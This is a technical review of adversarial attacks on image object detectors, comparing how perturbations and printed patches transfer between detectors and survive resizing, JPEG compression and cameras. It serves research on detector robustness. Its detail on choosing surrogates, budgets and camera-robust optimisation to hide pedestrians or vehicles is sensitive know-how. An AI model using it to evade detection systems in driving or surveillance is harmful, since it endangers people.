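Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD with each of seven detectors as the only surrogate and tested each attack on all seven. Of the 49 surrogate-victim pairs, seven are white-box and 42 are transfers. The team used 500 random images from the COCO validation set, a perturbation budget of 10/255 and at most ten rounds per image. With a single surrogate, EBAD has no weights to tune, so the results should be close to pure transfer.

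One of the seven, GLIP, is an open-vocabulary detector. Pretraining on pictures paired with text lets it look for objects that a user names. Its backbone is a Swin Transformer, which comes in sizes from Swin-T (tiny) to Swin-L (large).

The table shows relative drops in mAP, probably at an IoU of 0.5, as in the group's next experiment. The two transfer columns are averages calculated from the published pairs. The noise column comes from that experiment, which used all 5,000 validation images, so it is only a rough guide here.

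| Victim | Backbone | White-box | Other ResNet-50 surrogates | Surrogates with other backbones | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 27.4% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 22.8% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
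| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 43.4% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 14.9% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 3.3–4.1% |

EBAD was a weak attack in this setting, even with full access. On DETR, the white-box perturbation did no more damage than perturbations from unrelated detectors. AFOG cut DETR's mAP by 90% with a smaller budget, so the weak result can't be because DETR is hard to attack. EBAD tries to relabel objects, which lowers mAP less than a general attack does. It also left much of its budget unused. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the average change shrank from about ten levels to about five over the rounds. In a separate test of Faster R-CNN on the full validation set, one round lowered mAP by 24.3% and ten rounds by only 22.4%.

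The choice of victim made more difference than the choice of surrogate. The average loss over the transfers ranged from 4.4% to 11.1% across victims, but only from 6.4% to 8.0% across surrogates.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness to white-box attacks is not correlated with its robustness to transferred ones. Their best example is the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, which had the largest white-box loss and the smallest transfer loss. Across all seven detectors the correlation is about −0.2, but seven points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

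### Unseen detectors and the noise baseline

For the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues made three sets of perturbed images and tested many more detectors on them. The number of detectors is 26 in the text, but the results table has 23 rows. A few of these detectors also served as surrogates. EBAD tuned its weights on RetinaNet throughout, so the attack was pure transfer for most of the others. A fourth set had only random noise added, with an L∞ norm of 10.

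This table shows relative drops in mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for some of the victim models. The two surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the group of four also included FCOS and SSD. In the last column, GLIP with a Swin-T backbone replaced Faster R-CNN.

| Victim | Backbone | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 5.21% | 19.83% | 27.56% | 12.10% |
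| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.54% | 16.61% | 25.47% | 12.50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.32% | 15.14% | 23.29% | 12.15% |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 2.41% | 7.03% | 9.45% | 5.93% |
| RTMDet-L | Convolutional | 3.78% | 7.41% | 9.88% | 6.98% |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.94% | 4.26% | 6.33% | 4.78% |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 2.91% | 5.82% | 9.14% | 7.95% |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.45% | 4.12% | 6.06% | 4.90% |

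Without the noise column, the result for Grounding DINO, the other open-vocabulary detector in the test, could be mistaken for weak transfer. With a Swin-B backbone, it lost 4.12% of its mAP to the attack from two surrogates, but it lost 2.45% to random noise alone. The optimisation therefore added less than two percentage points to the loss, compared with eleven on DETR.

The strength of the noise baseline is unclear. If the noise changed every pixel value by ten levels, it was stronger than EBAD's final perturbation, which makes the attack look weaker by comparison. If the noise was spread evenly between −10 and 10, the typical change was five levels, matching EBAD's. Either way, the newer detectors mostly lost less to noise than the older ones with ResNet backbones, so part of their resistance to the attack may be a general tolerance of damaged images.

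Going from two surrogates to four increased the loss on every victim in the results table. Nguyen and colleagues credit the variety of the larger group, which fits the gradient calculation in the previous section. But they did not try four similar surrogates, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from variety and how much from number. Adding FCOS also put a second ResNet-50 in the group, which may have helped against the many victims with ResNet backbones.

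The paper describes the losses of RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO as all below 10%. This holds with two surrogates, but six of the eleven versions of these detectors lost more than 10% with four surrogates, including one GLIP model that lost 13.57%.

### Losses on small objects

Nguyen and colleagues also split the results by object size, defining small objects as those that cover less than 32 by 32 pixels and large ones as those that cover more than 96 by 96. The figures below are relative drops in mAP for the attack from two surrogates, with mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

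| Victim | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 27.2% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (a surrogate) | 20.8% | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 11.9% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

Grounding DINO's average combines very different results for large and small objects. The perturbations hardly affected its accuracy on large objects but reduced its accuracy on small ones, which would include distant pedestrians in a street scene, by almost an eighth. YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 is the exception, although the paper lists YOLOv3 among the detectors with the largest gaps.

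Some of the pattern may arise because detectors already score lower on small objects, and a relative drop divides by the clean score. If a detector scored 25 on small objects and 60 on large ones, losing 5 points on each would be a drop of 20% and about 8%, respectively. There is also no noise baseline by object size, and noise may well harm detection of small objects more too. The results therefore show a larger relative drop for small objects on these images, but not that small objects are especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

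They don't conflict with the difficulty of hiding crowds of small faces, which came from interference between neighbours.

### One attack, two copies of YOLOv3

A perturbation can fail to transfer even between two detectors with the same name. Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their benchmark after testing it on two implementations of YOLOv3, one that came with the attack's own code and one from MMDetection, a software library that both groups used for their detectors. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC at an IoU of 0.5.

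| TOG version | TOG's own YOLOv3 | Relative drop | MMDetection's YOLOv3 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72% | | 75.84% | |
| Untargeted | 1.88% | 98% | 59.47% | 22% |
| Vanishing | 17.22% | 78% | 66.87% | 12% |
| Fabrication | 37.09% | 53% | 68.15% | 10% |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53% | 74% | 70.24% | 7% |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44% | 79% | 69.68% | 8% |

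The architecture fixes how the layers connect, but each team trains its own weights, probably on different images, and may resize the input differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The attack still had some effect on the second copy, since random noise lowered the performance of MMDetection's YOLOv3 by only 2.8% in the other study (on COCO, with a slightly larger budget). But the drop from 78% to 12% makes the white-box figure nearly useless for predicting how well the attack will hide objects from another copy.

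Results for plain TOG underestimate how well gradient attacks can transfer. The strengthened version of TOG in the OSFD paper cut YOLOv3's mAP by 46% using perturbations computed on a surrogate with a different architecture.

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, reach a more favourable verdict on TOG, concluding that it transfers. They trained large and small versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on each of seven combinations of three collections of ship photographs. They then used each of the resulting 42 detectors to attack all 42, for a total of 1,764 attacks.

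Manasut and colleagues' test favoured transfer in several ways. All the models came from one software library, and many pairs shared training images. In 252 of the attacks, surrogate and victim had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. The test also merged all types of vessel into a single class. Even so, some victims scored higher on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. Only the fabrication version of the attack was tested, so the conclusion applies more to false ships than to missing ones.

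### Four attacks on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues chose recent, effective attacks with public code. OSFD distorts backbone features. EBAD and CAA, the context-aware attack, make detectors mislabel objects, and both used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates. Phantom Sponges adds the same pattern, computed here on YOLOv3, to every image. They excluded AFOG because it worked poorly once the images were returned to their original size.

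All seven detectors were trained on COCO, and the test images came from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The table shows relative drops in mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The EBAD and CAA results use ε = 30, and the EBAD version shown queried YOLOv3. An asterisk marks results where the attack had access to the detector being tested.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
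|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8% | 92.1%* | 74.5%* | 91.3%* | 70.4% | 67.3% | 16.0%* |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 95.7%* | 72.5%* | 90.7% | 95.7%* | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 18.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4%* | 10.9% |
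| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

OSFD was by far the most effective attack. Its perturbations, computed on YOLOv3, cut mAP by 84% or more on six of the seven detectors, including YOLOv3 itself. This independent test confirms the OSFD paper's main claim. OSFD took an average of 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

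Winter and colleagues rate EBAD as more transferable than CAA, based on results of 12.1% versus 10.6% on YOLOX, but CAA did slightly better on FCOS and DETR. Overall, the two attacks transfer about equally well. They also define ε differently, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

The benchmark doesn't compare the attacks with random noise, and this matters most for Phantom Sponges. Its pattern was computed on YOLOv3 but hurt four unseen detectors slightly more than YOLOv3 itself. A perturbation that exploited something specific to YOLOv3 should hurt that detector more, so ordinary image damage may explain a good part of these losses.

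EBAD looks much stronger here than in the first study, and the larger ε is not the main reason. With ε at 10, as in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it still cut YOLOv3's mAP by 71%, whereas they measured a 20% cut with the same two surrogates. Nguyen and colleagues capped the attack at ten rounds and used COCO, whose photographs tend to show more objects than those in PASCAL VOC. An attack that relabels one chosen object per image lowers mAP less when the image has many others.

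### What the benchmark can't show about vanishing

None of the four attacks is a pure vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code. Their class-blind score can't isolate vanished detections, since false boxes lower it too. A better indicator is the share of labelled objects whose most confident well-placed box has the right class. After OSFD attacks crafted on YOLOv3, this share fell from 89.8% to about 31% on Faster R-CNN and from 91.9% to about 31% on DETR. So nearly a third of the objects still had a well-placed box of the right class, although mAP had fallen by about 90%.

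The difference is larger on DINO. The strongest attack, OSFD from Mask R-CNN, lowered mAP by 40.2%, yet 79% of the objects still had a correct box, compared with 96.9% on clean images. Much of the lost mAP must have come from false boxes. The share of objects with a correct box does not account for a system's confidence threshold, and a strict threshold could turn some of those detections into misses.

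In the table of localisation and classification results, the row for Mask R-CNN repeats the row for FCOS, including the clean scores. This looks like a copying error, so only the mAP figures for Mask R-CNN are usable.

### Do attacks fail on transformers?

Winter and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly to one transformer-based detector, DINO with a Swin-L backbone. They conclude more broadly that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors, and they describe a gap between convolutional networks and vision transformers, but their results don't support claims that general.

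Using a transformer in only one part of the detector gave little protection against OSFD perturbations generated on YOLOv3. DETR, which processes ResNet features with a transformer, lost 89.5%, and a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone and convolutional detection layers lost 85.5%.

Not all the convolutional detectors did badly. YOLOX lost only 10.6% to CAA and 12.1% to EBAD, while DETR lost more than half its mAP to each. Similarly, in the first study, the convolutional RTMDet-L lost 9.88% to the attack from four surrogates, while DETR lost 25.47%. Recent, accurate detectors resisted transfer better than old ones, whether or not they contained a transformer.

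The paper gives 27.3% as OSFD's largest reduction in DINO's performance, but its table lists a 40.2% reduction when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, whose backbone is related to DINO's. The reduction was 15.4% when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Attacks made with the Swin-T surrogate also transferred well to convolutional detectors, reducing their performance by 67% to 90%. In tests with visible patches, *AdvSerial* (2026) likewise found stronger transfer from a detection transformer to YOLO than the reverse.

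DINO's resistance may come from its backbone and pretraining rather than its design. Swin-L is much larger than Swin-T, and developers usually pretrain it on more images. DINO also had the highest clean accuracy of the seven detectors. Outside the benchmark, AugTrans transferred well to a DINO detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, which suggests that the design isn't what protects it. AFOG's white-box success against the Swin-L version shows that this version isn't immune to small perturbations either. A proper test would attack DINO with several backbones, all trained on the same data, using the same images.

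The surrogates in these tests were also several years older than the victim detectors, because much of the public attack code depends on old versions of MMDetection that don't include DINO or recent YOLO models. Low transfer under those conditions is weak evidence about how well perturbations transfer between modern detectors.

### The dispute over shared backbones

Nguyen and colleagues report that crafting an attack on a surrogate with the victim's backbone does not guarantee a large drop in the victim's performance. FCOS and DETR both lost less than 10% under attacks from every ResNet-50 surrogate. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the detector.

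Both can be true, because a shared backbone may increase transfer without making it large. Keeping the victim fixed and changing the surrogate tests this better than comparing different victims, because some victims are more vulnerable to every attack. The two independent studies allow three such comparisons.

In the 49 pairs, ResNet-50 victims lost 9.9% on average under attacks from other ResNet-50 surrogates and 7.9% under attacks from the remaining surrogates. Most of that difference came from attacks between Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. ResNet-50 surrogates were less effective than the others against the three victims with other backbones.

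In the test on unseen detectors, when GLIP replaced Faster R-CNN as EBAD's second surrogate, the loss rose on all seven detectors with Swin backbones and fell on all sixteen others. Four of the seven were versions of GLIP with the same Swin-T backbone as the surrogate, so their results are unsurprising. On the other three, GLIP with Swin-L and the two Grounding DINO models, the loss rose by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

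OSFD reports the same result on a larger scale. Changing its surrogate from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN increased the loss by about four points on FCOS and DETR, which share Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone. The change reduced the loss by 8 to 14 points on Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, which have different backbones.

The study that argues for the importance of the backbone also contains one clear counterexample. A Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone kept 22.4 of its 31.8 mAP under a perturbation from Mask2Former, a segmentation model that also uses Swin-T, but only 11.5 under a perturbation from RetinaNet with ResNet-50. All else being equal, an attacker should still prefer a surrogate whose backbone matches the victim's, but the strength of the perturbation and the victim's general robustness can easily outweigh the match. Neither independent study includes a face detector, but the FacePoison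 results fit the same general pattern.

### Open-vocabulary detectors and recent YOLO versions

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors' resistance may come from their architecture, training strategy or larger training sets. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared open-vocabulary detectors on images with natural damage such as motion blur, pixelation and air turbulence. Models with similar vision backbones were about equally robust, and their features degraded at similar layers. Pretraining strategy and supervision from captions made little difference.

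If this carried over to adversarial perturbations, Swin backbones would explain the low losses of GLIP and Grounding DINO, rather than training on text. The EBAD results are consistent with that. Under the attack from two surrogates, the four versions of GLIP with Swin-T lost between 6.8% and 9.1%, and the one with Swin-L lost 4.3%. But natural damage isn't optimised to fool a detector, so a detector could tolerate blur and still be easy to attack.

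Pathak and colleagues also found that robustness depended mainly on the kind of test images. A collection with large, isolated objects made detectors look more robust than they were. Grounding DINO lost much more accuracy on small objects, so its average loss on COCO would probably understate the effect on footage full of distant people.

The evidence is thinner for recent YOLO versions. The ship study tests faint perturbations on versions up to YOLOv8. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports losses of 8% to 9% of mAP for YOLOv8 to YOLOv11, but from visible patches not optimised for those detectors.

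## How visible and how durable are the perturbations?

An attacker's image usually changes before it reaches a detector. A website may shrink and compress it, and if the pattern is printed on an object, a camera has to photograph it. These steps tend to erase faint, fine-grained patterns, so a perturbation usually has to be more visible to survive them.

### Measuring visibility

The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, whereas the L2 norm combines all the changes. For a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, dividing the L2 norm by 750 gives the typical change per value. Neither norm depends on the picture itself, although people notice speckles sooner on a clear sky than on foliage.

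Structural similarity (SSIM) does depend on the picture. It compares two images x and x′ one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in the window of x, μ′ and σ′² are those of x′, σₓₓ′ is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. Suppose a perturbation raises half the values in a window by eight levels and lowers the rest by the same amount, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. With the usual constants, the window scores about 0.48 on a perfectly even sky and 0.98 on foliage whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40 levels.

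LPIPS passes both images through a classifier network and compares the features at several layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert a_l \odot \left(f_l(x)_{hw} - f_l(x')_{hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where f_l gives the normalised features at layer l, H_l and W_l are the height and width of that layer's grid, and a_l holds weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A higher score means that the images look more different.

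Winter and colleagues applied all four measures to the attacks in their benchmark. The table gives averages over the PASCAL VOC test images, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 7 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
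| Phantom Sponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

SSIM ranks the attacks in the same order as LPIPS, and L2 swaps only one pair. L∞ is a poor guide to visibility. EBAD at ε = 30 has a smaller maximum change than CAA at ε = 10, but its LPIPS is three times as high. On a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, EBAD's L2 norm would mean a typical change of about 16 levels, and CAA's about 6.

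Winter and colleagues make the same point with OSFD. It has the lowest L∞ in the benchmark, yet its LPIPS from YOLOv3 (0.19 in their text, 0.20 in their table) is nearly double EBAD's at ε = 10. However, resizing complicates this comparison. OSFD resizes images during the attack, and they measured L∞ at that size but the other three quantities after returning the images to their original size. PASCAL VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so changes of up to 7 levels can produce an L2 norm of at most about 6,060. The measured average is 8,256, so some of the L2 norm must come from resizing, and part of the LPIPS score may too.

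Winter and colleagues could hardly perceive attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3. They describe these cut-offs as informal impressions and did not test them on viewers. LPIPS also varies widely between images under the same attack. CAA at ε = 30 has a mean LPIPS of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so its images range from well below 0.2 to far above 0.3.

By these cut-offs, the earlier EBAD and CAA transfer results came from visibly altered images, because both attacks used ε = 30. Lowering CAA's ε to 10 makes its changes hard to see but removes most of its transfer. The relative drop in mAP shrinks from 41.2% to 17.7% on FCOS, from 54.7% to 23.9% on DETR and from 10.6% to 3.8% on YOLOX. On Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates, it shrinks only from 95.7% to 89.0%.

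### Why ε means different things

The measurements above show that the largest change a given ε allows depends on what ε limits. In EBAD, ε limits the finished perturbation, and the largest change equals ε exactly. In CAA, ε limits only each step, and a setting of 10 led to an average maximum change of 43.5 levels. In Phantom Sponges, ε limits the L2 norm, so a few values can change a great deal if most change little. A limit enforced on an enlarged copy may also not hold once the image returns to its original size. Some papers count in steps of 1/255 and others in whole levels. An ε can therefore be compared between papers only if both state the norm, the scale and the image to which it applies.

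### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker can also limit the number of pixels that change, measured by the L0 norm, instead of how much each one changes. Adversarial Semantic Contour, a vanishing attack that Winter and colleagues describe in their survey, uses an L0 budget and perturbs only a few pixels around an object's outline. Its developers tested it on eight detectors, including three detection transformers, and counted a detection only if its confidence passed a threshold set for that detector.

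A perturbation can be visible even if it changes few pixels. Suppose an attacker alters 600 pixels along a pedestrian's outline, shifting each colour value by 100 levels. That is about 0.3% of a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, and the L2 norm is 4,243, almost the same as for EBAD at ε = 10. EBAD spreads its change over the whole picture, where it may pass for noise, whereas a line of discoloured pixels around a person might stand out. The benchmark includes no pure vanishing attack, so it has no LPIPS score for an attack like this.

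### What resizing removes

AFOG, the white-box attack with a learned map, can lose most of its effect when the perturbed image is resized. Winter and colleagues ran it on DETR with a maximum change of 30 levels, nearly four times the limit in the AFOG paper. On PASCAL VOC, DETR's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 80.3% on clean images to 13.23% on perturbed images kept at the size AFOG had worked on, a relative drop of 84%. When they returned the perturbed images to their original size before running the detector, mAP was 66.56%, a relative drop of 17%.

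Detectors usually resize an image to a standard size before processing it. A common setting for DETR makes the shorter side 800 pixels long, so a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels becomes about 1,067 by 800. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged copy can change about 2.56 million color values, but the original file holds only 562,500. Shrinking the perturbed copy to the original size therefore removes much of the perturbation, and enlarging it again does not restore the lost detail.

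Shrinking an image replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages, a process called interpolation. If interpolation averages pixels in pairs, a pattern that repeats every p pixels keeps a fraction cos(π/p) of its strength. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has p = 2 and disappears. One that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 71%, and one that repeats every 16 keeps 98%.

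An attacker can prepare for resizing by optimising the perturbation at the image file's resolution, or by resizing the image at random during the attack. The random enlargement and blur in OSFD should also help its patterns survive resizing. The AFOG result therefore shows that a white-box score measured inside the detector's own pipeline may not apply to a photograph that someone saves and uploads, but not that resizing stops faint perturbations in general.

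### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG compression separates an image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then expresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the coefficient c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG's quantization steps are larger for fine patterns, which people see less well. At a quality setting of 75, the standard brightness table has a step of 8 for the coarsest pattern and 50 for the finest.

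Suppose a perturbation randomly raises or lowers each brightness value in a block by eight levels. Each coefficient then typically changes by about 8, which can move the coarsest coefficient to the next step. The finest coefficient is often close to zero, and compression rounds it back to zero unless it reaches 25. Compression therefore removes the fine part of the perturbation and keeps much of the coarse part. If the perturbation is stronger, more of its coefficients survive the rounding.

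Early measurements on image classifiers fit this account. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often, but not always, reversed much of the accuracy loss from small gradient-sign perturbations, and that it was not enough against larger ones.

JPEG had less effect on the face-detector attack by Bose and Aarabi. At a quality of 75, the detector found 5% of the altered faces, up from 0.5% without compression. At very low quality, it found most of them. Bose and Aarabi set no fixed perturbation budget, so their perturbations may have exceeded 8/255. Their test on one face detector from 2018 also gives little indication of how JPEG affects AFOG, OSFD or other recent attacks.

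### Optimising for a camera

A camera changes far more than the size of an image. The object appears at different distances and angles, the light varies, and the sensor adds noise. Attacks on printed objects therefore usually rely on expectation over transformation, the technique that AugTrans applies to faint perturbations. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, traces it to work by Athalye and colleagues in 2017. For a printed patch p, the objective becomes

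$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(A(x,p,t)\right)\right]$$

where 𝒟 is a set of scenes, 𝒯 is a set of viewing conditions, and A places the patch in scene x as it would appear under conditions t. The loss 𝓛 is low when the detector misses the object.

For example, suppose one patch lowers a person's score to 0.1 from the front, but only to 0.7 from the side and 0.8 from further away. A second patch lowers it to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 in the same three views. The first patch is much better from the front, but its average score is 0.53, compared with 0.40 for the second. With a detection threshold of 0.5, only the second patch hides the person in all three views.

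The objective has no ε, so it doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. Niederhut explains that earlier attacks kept their changes small so that nobody would notice the altered image and stop it. Attacks on physical objects assume that nobody can intervene between the camera and the detector, so they limit the area of the pattern and let the pixels take any value. Large changes also make up for the small area. In the linear model from earlier, changing one-sixteenth of the values by 128 levels has about the same effect as changing all of them by 8, if the detector is equally sensitive everywhere. An eight-level change would also be hard to preserve through printing, changing light and sensor noise.

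### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Researchers disagreed early on about whether a moving camera makes such attacks harmless. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, and that a perturbed sign would fool the detector from only a few of them. In December, Eykholt and colleagues answered with a note on stickers that could make a detector ignore a stop sign. Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* the same month.

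Both positions can be correct. A pattern optimised for one view need not work from another, but visible stickers can be optimised for many views. Distance and angle still matter for visible patterns, as later tests with printed clothing confirm.

### Patches pasted into digital images

Two papers from April 2026 report patches that transfer between detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch called AdvAD on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each detector during the attack. SSD was the only detector in their main test that had not been used to compute the patch. The table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU of 0.45.

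| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| White | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| T-SEA, an earlier attack, from YOLOv5 | 28.2% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| AdvAD, from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

The patch sits in the middle of the object, so even a plain white one can hide part of what the detector needs. Compared with a white patch, AdvAD caused a relative drop of 38% on SSD, and T-SEA caused a drop of 23%. AdvAD's improvement over T-SEA is consistent with a benefit from using several surrogate models, but results on SSD, a single older detector, are weak evidence that the attack transfers to unseen detectors in general.

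In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present TriPatch, an attack that uses a single patch to lower confidence scores, displace boxes and interfere with NMS. They computed a patch on each of eight detectors and tested every patch on all eight. They treated each detector's output on clean images as the correct answer, so every clean score is 100% by definition. Patches computed on the other seven detectors reduced mAP on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, to 12–21% for YOLOv8 and 32–44% for Faster R-CNN.

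Those ranges follow the text, in which the columns of the results table are the victims, but the table's labels make them the surrogates. The text is probably right, because if the labels were correct, a patch computed on YOLOv2 would leave Faster R-CNN at 1%, while one computed on Faster R-CNN itself would leave it at 28%. The comparison also has no plain patch as a control, so it does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the person.

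*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares random and optimised patches on car roofs, using a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. The detector's mAP was 56.2% on clean images, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with an optimised one, so most of the loss came from placing any busy pattern on the car.

They also optimised patches with simulated rain, snow and fog, and concluded that this did not help. That conclusion depends on the measure. In all six comparisons, patches optimised without weather reduced objectness scores more, but patches optimised with weather left a lower mAP. On the roof, for example, the patch optimised with weather reduced objectness by 54% and left an mAP of 4.1%, while the patch optimised without it reduced objectness by 73% and left an mAP of 6.0%.

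### Tests in a driving simulator

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also placed AdvAD on trucks in CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, and rendered the scenes from several viewpoints. A simulator can reproduce changes of angle and perspective without printing, but it does not reproduce every fault of a printer or sensor. The paper presents these results as example pictures, without success rates. The attack reduced mAP, displaced boxes and created false detections, so the examples do not establish how often a truck would go undetected.

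### Printed patterns in front of a camera

Attacks generally have smaller effects in photographed tests than in digital ones. Niederhut's survey describes a T-shirt by Xu and colleagues whose printed patch hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about 79% of the time in digital tests and 63% on camera. On Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from about 65% to 52%.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) studied patterns that lower objectness scores and tested them in digital images, on posters and on clothing. The table combines the success rates Niederhut gives for its prints and for Xu and colleagues' T-shirt with results from Niederhut's own experiment. Success means the detector found no person. The first three rows are approximate and show the best published figure for each detector, so they do not all measure transfer.

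| Printed pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt with a patch (Xu) | 63% | | 52% |
| Whole shirt (Wu) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Large poster (Wu) | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Repeating pattern from YOLOv2 (Niederhut) | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeating pattern from YOLOv3 (Niederhut) | 53% | 100% | 0% |

Niederhut's two patterns each cover a whole shirt with copies of a small design. Both worked very well on the detector used to compute them, but only one transferred to another version of YOLO, and neither transferred to Faster R-CNN. This seems to contradict papers that report good transfer. Niederhut suggests that those papers measured average precision, which also falls when a box is badly placed, whereas the success rate counts only missed people.

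The tests used about 200 video frames of one person standing two metres from the camera. They show that a pattern can work on camera, but are too narrow to predict how often it would work on other people in other places. Under these conditions, a patch worked better when printed larger, hiding the wearer in 43% of frames at 35 by 25 cm and 22% at 25 by 19 cm. However, a patch optimised for a smaller size failed almost completely at both print sizes, so area alone does not determine success.

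Niederhut also tried to reproduce three published clothing attacks, including those of Xu and Wu. None hid the wearer from any of the three detectors in any frame. This is weak evidence against the original results, because the prints came from screenshots of figures in the papers' PDFs, which may have lost the detail that made the patterns work. Wu and colleagues' pattern still lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.98 to 0.73, but that is far above the detection threshold of 0.4.

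Heavy downsizing weakened the photographed pattern far more than heavy JPEG compression did. Against YOLOv2, the success rate was 89% with the original 1920 by 1080 frames, 79% at half the width and height, and only 7% at a quarter. JPEG compression lowered the rate to 83% at quality 75 and 74% at quality 25. (Niederhut's text gives the largest loss from JPEG as 9 percentage points, but the table shows 15.) A bold printed pattern that withstands heavy compression can therefore still fail when the camera records it with too few pixels.

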